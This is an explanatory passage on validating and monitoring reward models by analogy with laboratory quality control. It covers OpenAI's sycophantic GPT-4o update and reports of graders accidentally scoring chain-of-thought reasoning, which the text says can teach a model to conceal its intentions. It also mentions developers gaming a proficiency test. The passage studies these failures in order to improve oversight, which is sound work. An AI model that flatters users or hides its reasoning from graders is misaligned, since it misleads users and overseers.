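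The chart is slow to reveal small shifts. According to Magnusson and colleagues, a shift of one standard deviation triggers an alarm in only about 7% of runs, so the developer would need about two weeks of daily checks to notice it. They also recommend basing the limits on at least 60 values collected over a year, because a shorter period usually misses some of the variation and makes the limits too narrow. Few reward models stay in use that long, so a developer can start with about 25 values and slightly wider limits, as the handbook suggests for a new method.

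Running many charts makes false alarms more likely. A laboratory that charts 20 independent substances will get at least one false alarm in about 10% of runs, and so would a developer who charted 20 independent properties of a reward model. The handbook's remedy is to base the limits for less important properties on the size of shift that matters instead of the usual scatter. In the medical filter with a standard uncertainty of 0.333 and a guard band of 0.55, a drift that raised every margin by 0.1 would increase the acceptance of borderline answers from 5% to 9%, and a drift of 0.2 would increase it to 15%. The developer might therefore set the action limits for the average margin at ±0.1.

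A saved scalar reward model may give a response exactly the same score every time, so limits based on the standard deviation of repeated scores would be useless. Laboratories check balances with a simpler chart that has only action limits, typically five units of the last digit displayed. The developer could likewise investigate whenever a stored response's margin moves by more than 0.01, which is well above ordinary rounding error.

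How often to run a control depends on how much work a failure would waste, since the laboratory may have to repeat every measurement made after the last control that passed. Eurachem's guide *Quality in Analytical Chemistry* (2026) reports that one control in every 20 samples is widely accepted for routine work, and that complex procedures may need one in every five, or even more frequent controls. In reinforcement learning, the policy has already learned from the faulty scores, so the developer has to return to a copy of the policy saved before the fault rather than just rescore old responses. Running the controls and saving a copy every 50 training steps would limit the loss to about 50 steps.

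Control samples must also be independent of the materials used for calibration. In an example from Magnusson and colleagues, a laboratory measuring nitrate might calibrate with a sodium salt and prepare the control from a potassium salt. If both came from the same stock solution, an error in that solution would affect both equally and the control would look normal. Control answers for a reward model have the same weakness if they are graded by the annotators who supplied the training labels.

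A control chart can show only that the reward model has changed, because the stored responses stay the same while training changes the policy's outputs. To find errors on the new outputs, the developer needs to collect new responses and have experts grade them.

### Known changes and the tests they call for

When a laboratory changes its staff, equipment or reagents, Thompson and colleagues ask it to show that the change has done no harm. Their guidelines set the minimum as one test for bias, which compares results on typical or control materials before and after the change. Larger changes call for more tests. The table applies this approach to reward models:

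| Change | Nearest laboratory case | Check for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| New base model | New major instrument | Repeat the full validation |
| New annotators | New batch of a variable reagent | Have old and new annotators label the same pairs |
| New rubric | Revised method | Confirm the measurand, regrade the reference answers and compare old and new scores |
| New serving software | Instrument service or software revision | Rescore stored responses under a realistic load |
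| New policy, or more training of the old one | New type of sample | Have experts compare its outputs, then retest bias and selectivity |
| Added reward signal | New term in the formula for the result | Test the combined reward, then a policy trained on it |

Annotators resemble polyclonal antibodies, a reagent that Thompson and colleagues single out. Animals produce these antibodies, so batches can differ even if the supplier follows the same procedure. Eurachem advises laboratories to test a new batch of a critical reagent against the old one while the old one is still usable. For a reward model, this means comparing the new annotators with the old ones before the old ones leave.

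Suppose the old and new annotators label the same 400 pairs, and the old ones choose the longer answer 52% of the time and the new ones 60%. The standard error of the difference is at most about 3.5 percentage points, so the 8-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the average advantage of the longer answer has risen from about 0.08 to 0.41. The comparison shows only that the groups differ, so the developer still has to decide which one is closer to the measurand.

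Changes to a hosted judge are harder to detect because the provider's server codes don't show whether the judge's rankings will stay the same, as Zhu and Zhang found. Only control samples show whether the scores have changed, but the developer should also record the model name returned with each response, since an undated name can start to refer to a different model.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

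In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, days after releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI gives its own account of the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

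For example, suppose the original reward scores an honest answer 1.0 higher than a flattering one. Adding the thumbs signal lowers that margin by 0.4, and a change to the data lowers it by 0.7. The honest answer still scores higher after either change alone, by 0.6 or 0.3 respectively. With both changes, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher, so training pushes the policy towards flattery.

Before release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, safety tests and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. The automated evaluations generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI decided to launch and later called that decision "the wrong call".

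The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The added reward signal is what should trigger revalidation here, but several of the usual checks would probably have missed the fault. A control chart for the primary reward model could have stayed flat, because the failure didn't require that model to change. The new signal might even have scored well on held-out thumbs ratings, since it could have predicted users' approval correctly. The A/B test's measures included thumbs ratings, the kind of data that had just become a reward, so the test had the same weakness as a laboratory control made from the calibration stock.

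A selectivity test on the combined reward would have had a better chance of detecting the shift. The developer could have had experts grade honest and flattering answers to the same prompts, then checked whether the new combination of signals moved the score margin towards the flattering answers. This would have worked only if the test prompts resembled the conversations in which the problem appeared. As a second check, the developer could have done a short training run and had experts compare the old and new policies. We cannot tell from the company's account whether either check would have detected the shift before release.

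Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and consider blocking a launch over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, improve its evaluations, sometimes add a trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. The commitment to block launches is the closest to laboratory practice, where a failed control stops the results from going out. But a laboratory sets its limits in advance, and there is no preset limit for a comment such as "felt slightly off". OpenAI could decide beforehand what result would stop a release, then ask its testers to compare old and new answers without knowing which is which.

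### What developers have disclosed

According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026), a language model judges how severe a response's undesirable behaviour is, and training lowers the reward accordingly. xAI also audits Grok 4.20 for deception, sabotage, sycophancy and overconfidence. Such an audit can expose a fault in the judge only if the audit's grader doesn't share it.

In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe a way to find out what a reward model has learned. They train a language model to write a rubric, or set of grading instructions. A judge uses the rubric to compare pairs of answers, and the language model earns more reward the more closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. The resulting rubric is a readable approximation of what the reward model favours.

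Sodhi and colleagues applied the method to two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ChatGPT's users and the other on those of experts in OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the first favoured accepting the user's premise, answering in a confident tone and giving concrete output "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. The rubric for the second penalised invented details. Sodhi and colleagues describe the first pattern as mild sycophancy and warn that optimising for it could repeat the GPT-4o failure. The two groups had also seen different prompts and answers, so the difference between the rubrics doesn't come entirely from whose preferences were used.

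Whenever developers change annotators, they could use this method to write a rubric for each of the old and new reward models and compare the two. The researchers suggest tracking how preferences shift as the data change. Developers can use the comparison to choose which biases to test for, but it can't replace the tests. For the first reward model, a judge using the rubrics made the same choice as the model in only about 76% of held-out pairs, so the rubrics could easily miss a new bias.

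Other disclosures concern graders that received information by mistake. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a grader scores that reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well and conceals its intentions. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that graders in some of OpenAI's training runs accidentally had access to the reasoning. OpenAI discovered this when it scanned earlier runs with a new automated detector.

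Anthropic had a similar fault, which exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and two other models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts this as at least the company's second independent such incident. The critics judge Anthropic's processes inadequate, though the public knows of these faults partly because the companies disclosed them.

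Testing the reward model alone would not reveal this fault, because the surrounding software was sending it the wrong input. Magnusson and colleagues advise that control samples ideally go through the entire measurement procedure. A developer could send two identical answers with very different reasoning through the full training system and check that their rewards match. Since the fault at Anthropic affected only some episodes, the developer would have to repeat this check in every type of training task.

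### What official rules require

The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 requires accredited laboratories to have a procedure for monitoring the validity of their results, to record the results so that trends can be detected, and to act when results fall outside criteria set in advance. It also requires them to compare their performance with that of other laboratories where suitable comparisons exist.

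Rules for AI are less specific about the instruments used in training. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. It also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology authorities. But the article does not mention reward models, and its performance requirements apply to the AI system itself. A developer could meet them by testing the finished system without validating the reward model used to train it.

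The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, comes closer. It calls for organisations to evaluate and document how effective their metrics and testing processes are. That would seem to cover a reward model that is also used as an evaluation metric, but the framework is voluntary.

### Comparing reward models across companies

In a proficiency test, an organiser sends portions of the same material to many laboratories, which measure it with their usual methods. The organiser then compares each result with an assigned value. A proficiency test is easier to arrange than a reproducibility trial, in which every laboratory must follow the same procedure. Reward model developers could take part in one without agreeing on a base model or a training recipe.

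Suppose an organiser circulates 300 pairs of medical answers, and each developer returns its reward model's choice for every pair. Choices are easier to compare than raw rewards, whose units may differ between models. A panel of physicians chooses the longer answer in 54% of the pairs, while the reward models choose it in 62% on average. A model that chooses it in 63% is only 1 percentage point above the models' average but 9 points above the physicians. Chemists sometimes use the participants' average as the assigned value, against which each result is judged. Doing this for reward models would be a mistake, because models built in similar ways can share a bias.

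Cost is a reasonable objection. If five physicians judge each of the 300 pairs at $10 a judgement, the labels cost $15,000. Ten developers who each commissioned their own set would pay $150,000 in total, while a shared set would cost $15,000 plus the organiser's expenses. Thompson and colleagues similarly argue that collaborative trials in chemistry are costly but often cheaper for the whole community than separate validations by every laboratory.

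Developers could take part without disclosing their reward models or training data. They would submit only the models' choices, and the organiser could identify each developer by a code number. In chemistry, proficiency statistics usually go only to participants, which protects companies but also keeps poor results from customers and regulators. A scheme meant to inform the public would have to publish more.

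Developers might also prepare for the test by training on old pairs, or by averaging several models when they normally use one. The organiser would need new pairs for each round and, if possible, a way to mix them into ordinary work so that the developer couldn't recognise them. Laboratories use blind samples in this way to check their own analysts.

Eurachem warns that new fields of analysis may have no suitable scheme. For reward models, factual correctness and arithmetic would be good places to start, because developers want roughly the same answers. A scheme should leave out questions such as which requests a chatbot should refuse. Companies deliberately follow different rules on these questions, so a disagreement between two reward models would not show that either was wrong.
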